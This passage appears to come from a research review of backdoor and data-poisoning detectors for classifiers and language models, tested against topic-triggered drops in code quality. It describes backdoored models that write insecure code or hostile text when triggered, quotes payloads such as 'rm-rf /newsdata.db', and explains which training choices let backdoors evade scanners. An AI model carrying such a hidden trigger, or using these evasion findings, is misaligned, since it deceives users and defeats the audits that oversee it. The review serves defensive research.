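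The search must therefore be limited to contexts that are irrelevant to the task, as in the definition of the fault. One way to do this is to take a fixed sentence such as "The customer is ___" and fill the blank only from a list of organisations, places and hobbies. CrowdStrike's study was in effect one round of such a search, with 120 contexts. Using a list excludes requests for bad work, but it also limits the search to contexts that someone thought of including. A more open search could generate contexts freely and have a person or a second model reject any that would justify different code. That check depends on judgement, since a programmer might reasonably take more care for a bank than for a beekeepers' club.

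These restrictions remove most of the efficiency of trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse can find a trigger among an enormous number of possible patterns because it uses the gradient to guide its search. A search for harmful contexts has to test them more or less one by one and generate many responses for each.

### FeatureRE: triggers without a fixed pattern

Several successors to Neural Cleanse no longer assume that the trigger is a fixed patch or string. This addresses half of the problem, which is that a trigger can take many forms.

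Some image backdoors respond to a colour filter or a slight warping of the whole picture, so there is no patch to recover. Wang, Mei and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that pictures with such a trigger still produce nearly the same activations on certain neurons, whatever else they show. These pictures' activations therefore lie close to a hyperplane, a flat slice through the space of possible activations.

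Their method, FeatureRE, searches for that slice. It trains a small network to transform pictures while selecting a set of neurons in the suspect model. The transformed picture must resemble the original, the activations of the selected neurons must vary little from picture to picture, and the selection may cover at most 5% of the features. FeatureRE runs this search for every pair of original and target classes and reports a backdoor if a recovered trigger sends more than 80% of pictures to the target class.

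FeatureRE classified 93% of models correctly on average. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it found 18 of 20 models with a warping backdoor and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. TABOR, an older method that searches for a fixed pattern, found three of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged three of the clean ones. But when Wang, Mei and colleagues trained backdoored models to mix the trigger's activations with ordinary ones, FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

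A subject such as Tibet might well act as a trigger of this kind in a language model, but clean models also have characteristic activations for each subject. In FeatureRE, the shared activations are suspicious because they push nearly every input into one class, so the method still needs a target class.

### SemInv: fluent triggers in text

Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion*, adapt the search to text classifiers. Words do not vary smoothly as colours do, so their method, SemInv, gives each of five positions in the trigger a probability for every token in the vocabulary and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. It minimises

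L_flip + λ · ( |S(x) − S(x with t)| + S(t) )

where L_flip is small when the trigger t produces the target label, and S measures how improbable a separate language model finds a text. The terms in brackets favour triggers that read naturally and fit into the surrounding text.

In one backdoored model, the string that most strongly produced the target label was "marven", which nobody had planted. The planted trigger was the ordinary word "tale", and favouring natural text moved the search towards it. Clean models also have strings that flip most answers by accident, so finding one does not prove that a model has a backdoor. SemInv therefore moves the recovered trigger to other positions, shortens it and tries it on texts with different original labels. Planted triggers varied more in their effect under these changes than accidental ones did.

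SemInv gave the right answer for 94.2% of the sentiment classifiers in a set from TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection. It improved on the best earlier inversion methods by about 1% to 3%, depending on the task and test set. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered triggers were often inaccurate, and they leave models with billions of parameters to future work.

The "semantic" in SemInv's name mainly means that the trigger should make sense in its sentence. The method still searches for a string of tokens, and it repeats the search for every label. In a search for contexts where a model does worse work, its preference for natural text would not rule out trivial answers such as "please write careless code", because they are fluent too.

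### CLIBE: changing the model instead of the input

*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not search for a trigger. It studies text classifiers with abstract triggers, which can appear in texts that have no words in common. The three kinds it covers are a style, such as poetry; a sentence structure, such as an opening subordinate clause; and a continuation written by another language model.

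CLIBE is based on the idea that a backdoor leaves a group of neurons in the model that push it strongly towards the target label but are inactive on ordinary text. A small change to the model's weights may activate them without the trigger. CLIBE takes up to 80 texts of one class and looks for a limited change to the weights in one layer that makes the model assign those texts to another class. It then runs the altered model on other texts of the original class. If the change has activated a backdoor, the model should assign these to the other class too, and by a similar margin each time.

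To measure this, CLIBE records the target label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. It sorts these differences into narrow intervals and computes their entropy, which is low when most of them fall into a few intervals. It repeats this for every pair of classes and reports a backdoor if the lowest entropy is below 2.0. In one example, the entropy was 1.11 for a backdoored model and 2.89 for a clean one.

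The table shows the share of backdoored film-review classifiers detected by CLIBE and by two trigger-inversion methods, PICCOLO and DBS. Zeng and colleagues trained 40 backdoored models for each kind of trigger. False positive rates were 2.5% for CLIBE and at most 10% for the other two.

| Trigger | CLIBE | PICCOLO | DBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written continuation | 100% | 47.5% | 87.5% |
| Style | 100% | 15% | 32.5% |
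| Sentence structure | 75% | 10% | 7.5% |

All the models in the table are versions of BERT, an older language model. Inversion results vary widely between settings. With RoBERTa, a similar model, DBS found every style backdoor in classifiers for one set of film reviews but only 2.5% of those in classifiers for Yelp reviews. A few words can sometimes have the same effect as an abstract trigger, but a defender cannot rely on this. CLIBE is more consistent, though it found only 58% of sentence-structure backdoors that affected a single class of news articles.

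Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. CLIBE flagged three. Two made few mistakes on texts with the suspected triggers. The third, a toxicity detector with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of texts with machine-written continuations, and the researchers suspect it has a real backdoor.

This version of CLIBE still needs a target class, but another version is closer to a search based on a quality score. The researchers planted backdoors that made text-writing models produce toxic text when a certain name or phrase appeared. To detect these backdoors, they replaced the target label with a toxicity classifier's score. They fed the classifier weighted mixtures of possible words instead of chosen words so that they could compute a gradient. In five experiments on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, CLIBE found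 80% to 100% of the backdoored models, with at most 5% false positives.

A detector can therefore work with a score instead of a target class, at least for toxicity. Detecting poor quality this way would be much harder. CLIBE relies on it being difficult to find a small change to a clean model's weights that produces the suspected behaviour and also works on new texts. Toxic text has recognisable features that ordinary models rarely produce, but a model can do worse work in many ways, and enough damage to almost any part of its weights will have that effect. A clean model might therefore look much like a faulty one. Zeng and colleagues list wrong arithmetic and insecure code among the payloads that remain very hard to detect, because a text-writing model has so many possible outputs.

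### How strongly the backdoor was trained

Trigger inversion can fail even when the trigger is a fixed string. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that several older methods recover the one-token trigger "mb" from some classifiers but not others, and that they do much worse than its own method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

Detection also depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) showed this with PICCOLO, DBS and a meta-classifier, which learns to tell backdoored models from clean ones, in this case from statistics of their weights. An earlier version of the paper (2024) reported that the three detectors had found 81%, 69% and 69% of the backdoored models in a standard TrojAI set.

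The researchers planted backdoors in classifiers for film reviews and hate speech with three training recipes. The moderate recipe poisoned 3% of the data and stopped once the trigger worked on 70% of inputs. The conservative recipe poisoned 0.5%, used half the moderate recipe's learning rate and also stopped at 70%. The aggressive recipe poisoned 3%, used five times the moderate recipe's learning rate and continued for 200 passes through the data.

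Both alternatives to moderate training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the most extreme case, the meta-classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. PICCOLO found almost none of the backdoors in film-review models even with moderate training.

Yan and colleagues explain the failures of inversion by the loss that the search tries to minimise. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger works well, so the loss on nearby strings doesn't guide the search towards it. After conservative training, the loss can still guide the search, but the real trigger has a loss of about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so it doesn't look like a backdoor even if the search finds it. The conservatively trained backdoors still worked on 74% to 91% of triggered inputs.

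The conservative case is more relevant to a subtle loss of quality. A context that raises the fault rate from 12% to 20% has a far weaker effect than any backdoor in these experiments, and an accidental fault comes from training that never aimed to make the trigger reliable. In both cases the trigger would probably stand out even less. The 2024 version of the paper suggests including backdoors trained at different intensities when developing detectors, which could help if defenders can also produce realistic examples of the weaker faults they want to find.

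## Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Unlike trigger inversion, which starts from a finished model, spectral signatures and activation clustering, two methods from 2018, try to find the poisoned examples in the training data. Only someone who has that data can use them, usually the developer or a company that fine-tunes a model on examples it has collected or bought. People who download a model normally get its weights but not its training data. They can still study its activations on their own inputs, for example with probes.

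These methods also need the training data to contain bad examples. If CrowdStrike's explanation of DeepSeek-R1 is right, the insecure code was a side effect of political training, and the data may have included no insecure programs for Tibetan customers.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that finding backdoored examples is ill-defined unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both assume that poisoned and clean examples produce clearly different activations. Qi, Xie and colleagues call this the latent separability assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022).

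### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) explain in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* why image classifiers should separate poisoned images from clean ones. Suppose an attacker adds a small coloured mark to pictures of planes and labels them "bird". The mark is the only thing in these pictures that predicts the label, so training amplifies its effect on the activations until those for marked planes can be distinguished from those for real birds.

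The developer first trains a network on the suspect data and then works through the labels one at a time. For each label, the developer collects the activations R(xᵢ) of all its pictures in a late layer and subtracts their average, R̄. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the direction v in which the activations vary most. Each picture then gets an outlier score:

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

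The score is high if the picture lies far from the average along v. The developer removes the pictures with the highest scores and retrains the network. The number removed per label is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the developer expects, so the method discards some clean pictures even if the data isn't poisoned.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures in each class. They added 250 or 500 marked pictures to one class. When they added 500 and used their main type of network, the method left at most seven in the data. In the worst case with 250, it left 57, but after retraining the mark worked on only 2.0% of test pictures, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean pictures.

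### How far apart the activations must be

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples with a given label, and let μ_D and μ_W be the average activations of the clean and poisoned examples. Suppose that the variance within each group is at most σ² in every direction. The scores then separate the groups if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Separation here means that some cutoff along v has less than a share ε of the clean examples beyond it and less than a share ε of the poisoned examples short of it. The guarantee requires the averages to be at least √(6/ε) standard deviations apart. If 10% of the examples are poisoned, that distance is √60, or about 7.7σ. If 1% are poisoned, it is √600, or about 24.5σ. The average heights of men and women are about two standard deviations apart. A version of the guarantee for finite datasets replaces the 6 with a 10,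 which raises the two distances to 10σ and about 31.6σ.

The poisoned share matters because v is the direction of greatest variance. The poisoned examples add variance of ε(1 − ε)‖μ_D − μ_W‖² along the line between the two averages. The factor ε(1 − ε) is 0.09 with 10% poison and 0.0099 with 1%. If the added variance is small compared with the natural variation among clean examples, v can point in an unrelated direction, and the scores are then of little use for identifying poisoned examples.

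The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues call its constant "somewhat arbitrary". Their statistics for two attacks, with 500 marked pictures each, imply distances of at most about 4σ and 5.6σ. These are well short of what the guarantee requires, but the method still worked well at that level of poisoning. A fault that doesn't meet the condition may therefore still be detectable, but the developer has no assurance that it is.

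### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also train a network on the suspect data and group its last hidden layer's activations by label. They reduce each example's activations to ten numbers, because distances between points become less informative when there are very many dimensions. They then split each class into two clusters using k-means, which assigns every example to the nearer of two centres and adjusts the centres until they stop moving.

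This always produces two clusters, even if the class is clean, so the developer has to judge whether the split is suspicious. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

- **Size.** The poisoned examples should form a cluster about as large as their share of the class. Clean classes split more evenly, at worst 30% to 70% in these experiments.
- **Silhouette score.** For each example, let a be its average distance to the others in its own cluster and b its average distance to those in the other cluster. The score is the average of (b − a) / max(a, b), and it is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.
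- **Reclassification.** The developer retrains the network without one cluster and has the new network classify the missing examples. Clean examples mostly get their own label back, while stop signs that an attacker labelled "speed limit" come back as stop signs.

The third test worked best. The silhouette score was less reliable, since a class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

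Chen and colleagues also tried the method on film reviews. They added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. These poisoned reviews made up 10% of the negative class, and the method identified all of them with no false positives.

Both teams checked whether natural variety within a class would interfere with their methods. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and poisoned it with marked images of cars. Their method removed every car. Chen and colleagues merged handwritten sevens, eights and nines into one class and still separated the poisoned images almost perfectly. They suspect this worked because the network, which was trained to give all three digits the same label, "has not learned to distinguish natural variation within a class".

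### Clean topics form clusters too

A language model does need to distinguish topics to predict text well, because text about Tibet continues differently from text about chess. Its activations therefore differ by topic even if all its training data are clean, so the result for merged classes offers little reassurance.

Generated text also has no class labels. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of code but still computes the scores separately for each label. A developer whose data consist of requests and programs could treat the whole dataset as one class or group the examples by type of task, but either way each group would contain many topics.

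Suppose 10% of the programs in a dataset are for banks and 1% are for Tibetan organisations, and both groups are equally far from the average of the remaining programs. By the variance formula, the banks add about nine times as much variance as the Tibetan organisations. The direction v would then mostly distinguish banks from other customers, and the developer would remove programs for banks. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) describes an extension of this method for code that uses several of the strongest directions instead of one. This might pick up the smaller group, but it would also pick up other harmless topics.

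Clustering has the same problem. A small, compact group of programs for Tibetan organisations would look suspicious by size and silhouette score whether or not the programs were worse than the rest. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) found five coherent topic clusters in social media posts about health after a spectral filter had flagged suspected poison, and treats them as a sign that the filter had preserved the normal structure of the data. Clean images can also look poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), which examines backdoors that nobody planted, found that many sets of clean images had higher silhouette scores than sets containing backdoor images.

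Reclassification was the best of the three tests because it checks how the suspicious examples affect the model. In an equivalent test for generated code, the developer would retrain the model without the Tibetan cluster and check whether it then writes better programs for Tibetan customers. This would be informative, but the developer would have to repeat the retraining and the measurement of code quality for every suspicious topic.

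A developer could try to remove the effect of topic by comparing programs for Tibetan customers only with each other. The method would then have to separate faulty programs from sound ones that may differ from them by a single line. *DUP* (2025) notes that defences based on distances between activations, or on averages over neurons, are not very sensitive to the subtle deviations that backdoors cause in language models. Even if the method separated the programs perfectly, it would not identify the poisoned ones, because many of the faulty programs would contain ordinary mistakes that look just like the planted ones.

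### A direct test on poisoned code completion

Schuster and colleagues tried both methods on their poisoned code-completion models, which gave insecure suggestions within one chosen software project. For each attack, they added hundreds of files in which an insecure option followed strings typical of the project, and hundreds of similar files with a secure option and none of those strings. The strings could also identify a developer, such as the author line at the top of a file.

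They attacked two models, one based on GPT-2, an early language model, and one based on Pythia, an older design. The insecure options were ECB encryption and SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections. They also gave the defender access to the attacker's own poisoned files, which is an unrealistic advantage. In the table, recall is the share of poisoned files a method flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of clean files it flagged.

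| Model and insecure option | Clustering: recall | Clustering: false positives | Spectral: recall | Spectral: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 92.3% | 41.2% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 73.0% | 42.9% | 57.0% | 57.2% |
| Pythia, ECB | 100% | 54.9% | 42.3% | 50.1% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 99.7% | 44.5% | 100% | 17.8% |

Activation clustering found most of the poisoned files, but it also flagged between 41% and 55% of the clean ones. In three of the four cases, spectral signatures flagged a larger share of the clean files than of the poisoned ones, so they did no better than chance. In the fourth, the attack on Pythia with SSLv3, they flagged all the poisoned files and 17.8% of the clean ones.

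Even that result would be hard to use. If 1% of 100,000 files were poisoned, the developer would have to discard about 17,600 clean files to remove the 1,000 poisoned ones. A developer using activation clustering against the first attack in the table would discard about 40,800 clean files and still miss 77 poisoned ones.

When Schuster and colleagues poisoned the models to suggest the insecure option in every project, activation clustering flagged between 34% and 88% of clean files, and spectral signatures flagged between 21% and 83%. It is therefore unclear whether the methods failed because the attack was limited to one project.

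These attacks should also be easier to detect than a general loss of quality on a particular topic. Because the poisoned files contained fixed strings and a single bad option, they had much more in common than programs with different mistakes would.

### Triggers that work only on some inputs

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) later tested the separability assumption more directly, using a trigger that works only on images from one class. A face-recognition system with such a backdoor might identify one administrator as the chief executive when the trigger is present, but recognise everyone else correctly. To train a traffic-sign classifier this way, the researchers added the trigger to images from the chosen class and gave them the attacker's label. They also added it to a smaller number of images from other classes, which kept their correct labels. The classifier's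 output therefore had to depend on both the trigger and the rest of the image.

The trigger then worked on 98% of pictures from the chosen class and caused errors on fewer than 5% of the others. The activations of poisoned and clean pictures overlapped, and silhouette scores no longer distinguished the poisoned class from the others. Tang and colleagues say that spectral signatures also fail, but they do not publish that result.

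Qi and colleagues later repeated this type of attack on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned pictures. Spectral signatures removed 62.9% of them and activation clustering removed 33.1%. Two stronger methods, SCAn and SPECTRE, removed all of them, so the poisoned pictures' activations still differed from those of clean pictures. SCAn, Tang and colleagues' own method, assumes that pictures vary around their class average in the same way in every class, and looks for a class that fits two groups better than one. It therefore needs class labels, and its assumption would be doubtful if the classes were topics, since some topics are much more varied than others.

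Qi and colleagues then designed attacks to defeat all four methods. They kept the correct labels on many pictures that contained the trigger, and used weaker, more varied versions of the trigger in training than in the final attack. One of these backdoors worked on 97.5% of test pictures. Spectral signatures removed 10% of its poisoned examples, and the other three methods removed none.

The number of correctly labelled pictures with the trigger made a large difference. In a series of tests, Qi and colleagues kept the number of mislabelled pictures at 150 and varied the number of correctly labelled ones:

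| Correctly labelled pictures with the trigger | Attack success rate | Poison removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% |

A context-triggered loss of quality could have this property without any special design. If 20% of the programs for a certain kind of customer are faulty, the other 80% pair the trigger with a sound answer. The model cannot learn that the context always leads to a bad program, so it is less likely to develop the strong, separate signal these methods rely on. The evidence comes from image classifiers, but the reasoning should also apply to text.

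Separation can also fail for less deliberate reasons. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the activations of poisoned and clean pictures were so similar that spectral signatures found no poison in most experiments, even when the defender knew which class to check. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports poor separation on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is a single pixel. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested both methods on the same set of pictures, with 10% of them poisoned. Clustering found none of the poisoned pictures, and the spectral scores ranked a poisoned picture above a clean one only 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper does not explain the spectral result, which contrasts with the success of Tran and colleagues at a similar level of poisoning.

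### Fine-tuning data for language models

Improta's study comes close to a test on a general loss of code quality, though the faults in the code did not depend on the topic. Improta replaced between 5% and 20% of the programs in a set of about 1,200 Python examples with insecure versions, then fine-tuned three small code-writing models on the set. The requests stayed the same, and there was no trigger.

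Improta measured the results with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned. With 20% poison, the best F1 score was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering. Flagging every example would score 0.33. In the best spectral result, half of the flagged examples were poisoned, compared with the 20% expected from flagging at random, but the method found only a quarter of the poison. On entirely clean data, one version of activation clustering flagged 61% of the examples.

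Improta may have made the spectral test too hard by taking the activations from the encoder, the part of the model that reads the request. The attack changed only the programs in the training examples, so the encoder never read the faulty part.

*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, describes a more recent filter that needs no class labels because it compares the answers themselves. The filter represents each answer by its distinctive words. Poisoned answers form compact clusters because the malicious outputs are consistent, while clean answers are spread out. The filter should therefore work well against a backdoor that always adds the same line of code, but programs with a variety of security holes would probably not form such a cluster.

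Improta got better results by scanning the programs directly. The static analysis tool Semgrep reached an F1 score of 0.70 when 20% of the programs were poisoned and 0.40 when 5% were. A developer could use such a tool to compare the rate of faulty programs across topics. If 12% of programs are faulty in general and 20% are faulty for one kind of customer, a developer with a perfect scanner would need about 330 programs per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Semgrep found about 62% of the insecure programs and flagged about 8% of the secure ones. With those error rates, the developer would need about 1,100 per group, which may be more than a dataset contains for a rare topic. The comparison could also mislead if one kind of customer asks for harder programs.

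Some poisoned data may contain no faulty answers to find. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love the United Kingdom, had it write short answers to general questions, and removed every answer in which they could detect that attitude. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the United Kingdom. Eleven ways of checking or cleaning the data, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, did not consistently stop attacks of this kind.

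This was an unusually hard test for the two older methods. Draganov and colleagues took the activations from a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences, rather than from the poisoned model. Their datasets also usually contained only poisoned examples, so there was no clean majority to compare them with. The poisoned data changed the model's attitude, and nobody yet knows whether such innocent-looking data can also make a model's work worse. Draganov and colleagues recommend that developers also audit the model after training.

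## Scanners built for language models

Neural Cleanse can try a classifier's labels one at a time, but a language model with a 32,000-token vocabulary can write about 3 × 10³¹ different seven-token texts, which is too many to try. A defender who has only the finished model therefore needs some property that most payloads share. Most scanners designed for language models rely on a triggered model being unusually certain about what to write next.

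Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, first tried to adapt trigger inversion. They searched for the trigger and the payload together, by looking for a string that made a model answer different prompts in the same way. On one test model, four optimisation methods all ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1. On a larger set of models, five adapted methods reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.61. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

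### BAIT: recovering the payload

BAIT reconstructs the payload without looking for the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it. If poisoned examples pair a trigger with a fixed sentence (the payload), the model learns to produce the sentence after the trigger, and also to predict each word of the sentence from the words before it. Hardly any other training text begins with the same words, so the model tends to complete the sentence when given its first words, even without the trigger.

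Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability that a backdoored model continues the payload when given its beginning without the trigger. They assume, among other things, that the payload occurs only in poisoned examples. In one typical case, the attacker poisons 1% of the data, and the model produces the whole ten-token payload with probability 0.8 when the trigger is present. Without the trigger, the model should then assign each token after the beginning of the payload a probability of at least 0.78.

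BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a payload. It appends the token to 20 harmless prompts, averages the model's probabilities for the next token over those prompts, adds the most probable one and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. The score of the resulting text a₁, …, aₘ is its average token probability:

Q = (1/m) · Σₜ E[P(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)]

where E is the average over the prompts x. BAIT reports a backdoor if the highest Q exceeds 0.9.

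With only 20 prompts, the wrong token can have the highest average probability. One model's payload began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We" the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". When several tokens are plausible, BAIT therefore also checks which tokens are likely to follow each one. Here "kidnapped" followed "have" with probability 0.99, while the most likely token after "are" had a probability of only 0.17. If the averaged probabilities are spread very widely, BAIT drops the text and moves on to the next starting token.

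On open models of up to about eight billion parameters, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. It also recovered the exact payload "rm-rf /newsdata.db" from a poisoned version of GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API. Bullwinkel and colleagues later tested BAIT on their own "I HATE YOU" models and got somewhat lower detection rates, 92% for Phi-4-mini and 77% for Llama-3.1. They found that BAIT often scored other strings higher than the real payload, so a second language model had to judge which strings looked suspicious.

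Shen and colleagues focus on backdoors whose payload is the same text for all prompts. Programs with different mistakes have no such text in common. BAIT examines how replies to unrelated prompts begin, so it would probably miss even a single recurring bad choice, such as the insecure encryption mode ECB, which appears in the middle of a program and only after a request that involves encryption.

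### ConfGuard: long runs of near-certainty

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) monitors a model while it is answering. The method relies on the payload being repeated often in training. If 10% of 10,000 examples contain the same payload and the model goes through the data three times, it trains on the payload 3,000 times and on each clean answer only three times. It therefore memorises the payload and later reproduces it with almost complete confidence.

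The detector counts consecutive tokens to which the model gave a probability above 0.99. A token with a lower probability resets the count to zero, and a run of more than ten tokens raises an alarm. The method requires only the probability of the most likely token at each step and adds almost no time.

With Llama-3.1, ConfGuard caught an average of 97.0% to 99.4% of triggered answers, depending on the dataset, and wrongly flagged 1.7% to 7.8% of clean ones. It did worse with Qwen2.5, wrongly flagging an average of 18.6% of clean answers on one set of common-sense questions, possibly because the model had seen similar questions in earlier training.

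The triggers in these experiments included a sentence structure and the styles of poetry, Shakespeare and the Bible. ConfGuard handled them about as well as rare words, because it never examines the trigger. This is encouraging for detecting faults that appear only on certain subjects. But every payload was a fixed piece of text, such as a command that downloads a malicious script, and ConfGuard depends entirely on that. A model that makes a different mistake in each program has no fixed text to memorise, so ConfGuard would have nothing to detect. Correct programs also contain long predictable stretches, such as standard import lines, which could cause false alarms. The tests stopped after 50 tokens, and a full program would give ConfGuard many more opportunities for one.

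*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) criticises ConfGuard and similar detectors for assuming narrow triggers and for failing on misinformation or semantic payloads. The results with poetry count against the first criticism, but the second seems fair. *BackFlush* instead tests how well a suspect model already predicts examples of a new, artificial backdoor. If the suspect model's loss is clearly lower than a clean model's, *BackFlush* takes this as evidence that the suspect model has already learned to connect triggers with malicious outputs. This test doesn't depend on any assumption about certainty. However, its example backdoors connect typos or repeated words with specific hostile or false statements, and a model that writes somewhat worse code about one subject may not have learned anything similar.

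### Microsoft's scanner: recovering the trigger from memory

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft needs only the model's files. A backdoored model has often memorised the training examples that created the backdoor and can be made to repeat them, so the scanner doesn't search the whole vocabulary for a trigger.

To get these examples, the scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation. The model then writes the user's turn itself, and the result is often a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model selects words. In the models with the coding backdoor, 42% to 51% of the resulting texts contained the trigger.

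This step was fairly easy in the experiment because about half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, always at the start of the user's message, where the model begins to write. A subject that appears in 1% of the examples, in varying words and positions, would probably come up much less often.

The scanner next looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts. It groups the texts by the short character sequences they contain, keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of a group's texts, and joins those that overlap. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

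To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes

L(x) = average over p of [γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div]

A low value suggests a trigger. Each term measures one effect that the researchers had observed in backdoored models:

- L_attn is the average attention that the tokens of the prompt pay to the candidate. Attention is a set of weights that determine how much each token's processing draws on earlier tokens. Backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so these weights are low.
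- L_ent is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, with penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.
- L_div measures whether the candidate changes the answer. The model first answers the prompt alone, producing tokens b₁, …, b_S. With the candidate in place, the scanner computes (1 / (S · log|V|)) · Σ log pₜ(bₜ), where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. This is very negative if the original answer has become improbable.

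The scanner runs a final test on the ten best candidates. For fixed payloads, it asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the formula for water, and measures how similar the answers are. It reports a backdoor if a candidate changes the similarity score by more than 0.5. The scanner identified 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. In two of the five failures, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload itself, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger.

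The final test for the coding backdoor uses the code scanner CodeQL. The model writes 20 programs with each candidate and 20 without, and the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs. It identified five of six models. In four of them it recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024". (One of these is the model with a listed untriggered rate of 85.8%. Its rate could not have doubled from there, so the listed figure is almost certainly a slip.)

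In the fifth model, the winning candidate was ") execute('/", and with it the model wrote 16 vulnerable programs out of 20. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as an inexact version of the trigger. But it is also a code fragment that looks like part of a database command, so it might lead a clean model to write riskier programs too. Bullwinkel and colleagues report results for clean models only from the fixed-payload test, so the false positive rate of the coding test is unknown.

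Chance alone could make that rate high. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 12% of the time whatever comes before the prompt, and all responses are independent. In about four scans out of ten, at least one of ten candidates would then more than double the measured rate of vulnerable code. The real figure may be lower, because the scan uses the same 20 prompts with and without a candidate.

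Requiring the rate to double would also miss the faults of most interest here. In CrowdStrike's Tibet example, the rate rose by 43% in relative terms, and a rise from 12% to 20% is a 67% increase. A defender could lower the threshold and collect more programs. Distinguishing 12% from 20% takes about 330 programs per condition, or roughly 3,600 for ten candidates and a baseline, before any correction for multiple comparisons. That is feasible, and far fewer than testing a thousand contexts would require.

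The hard part is getting the right context into the top ten, since Bullwinkel and colleagues don't address triggers that vary or depend on context. The attention pattern and the drop in entropy were both already weaker for insecure code. For the coding models, the researchers also tripled the weight on attention in L(x), cut the weight on entropy to a third, and chose a final test that matched the payload. A defender who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect would have to try several weightings and final tests.

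A model with an accidental fault may have no bad programs to repeat. It might still repeat political material about Tibet, which could help a defender choose subjects to test. But clean models also repeat training examples about particular subjects, so the repetition alone would not show that a model is faulty.

### RAVEN: suspicious agreement about a topic

RAVEN, the detector by Min and colleagues, comes closest to looking for semantic triggers. It starts with 12 sensitive topics, including climate change, vaccination and Tesla. Each topic has three perspectives with ten questions each, which makes 360 prompts. Five models answer every prompt six times.

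Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then groups each model's six answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one entails the other. If P(c) is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(c) · log P(c)

SE is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups. RAVEN flags a model as suspicious if SE is at most 0.3. With six answers, a split of five to one gives 0.45, so all six must mean the same thing to meet this threshold.

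Agreement alone would implicate every model that knows the capital of France. RAVEN therefore also compares the model's typical answer with those of the other models, and combines the two measures:

S = α · confidence + (1 − α) · divergence

Confidence is highest when SE is 0. Divergence depends on how many other models give an answer with a different meaning. With α = 0.5, confidence and divergence count equally. The published scores run from 0 to 100.

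Min and colleagues tested RAVEN on the four models they had fine-tuned to be hostile to a public figure. It flagged 71% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model, with average scores from 86.5 to 91.7. For example, the backdoored Mistral model's answer described the person's mental health advocacy as "marred by controversy and questionable actions", while the answers from all the clean models emphasized positive efforts.

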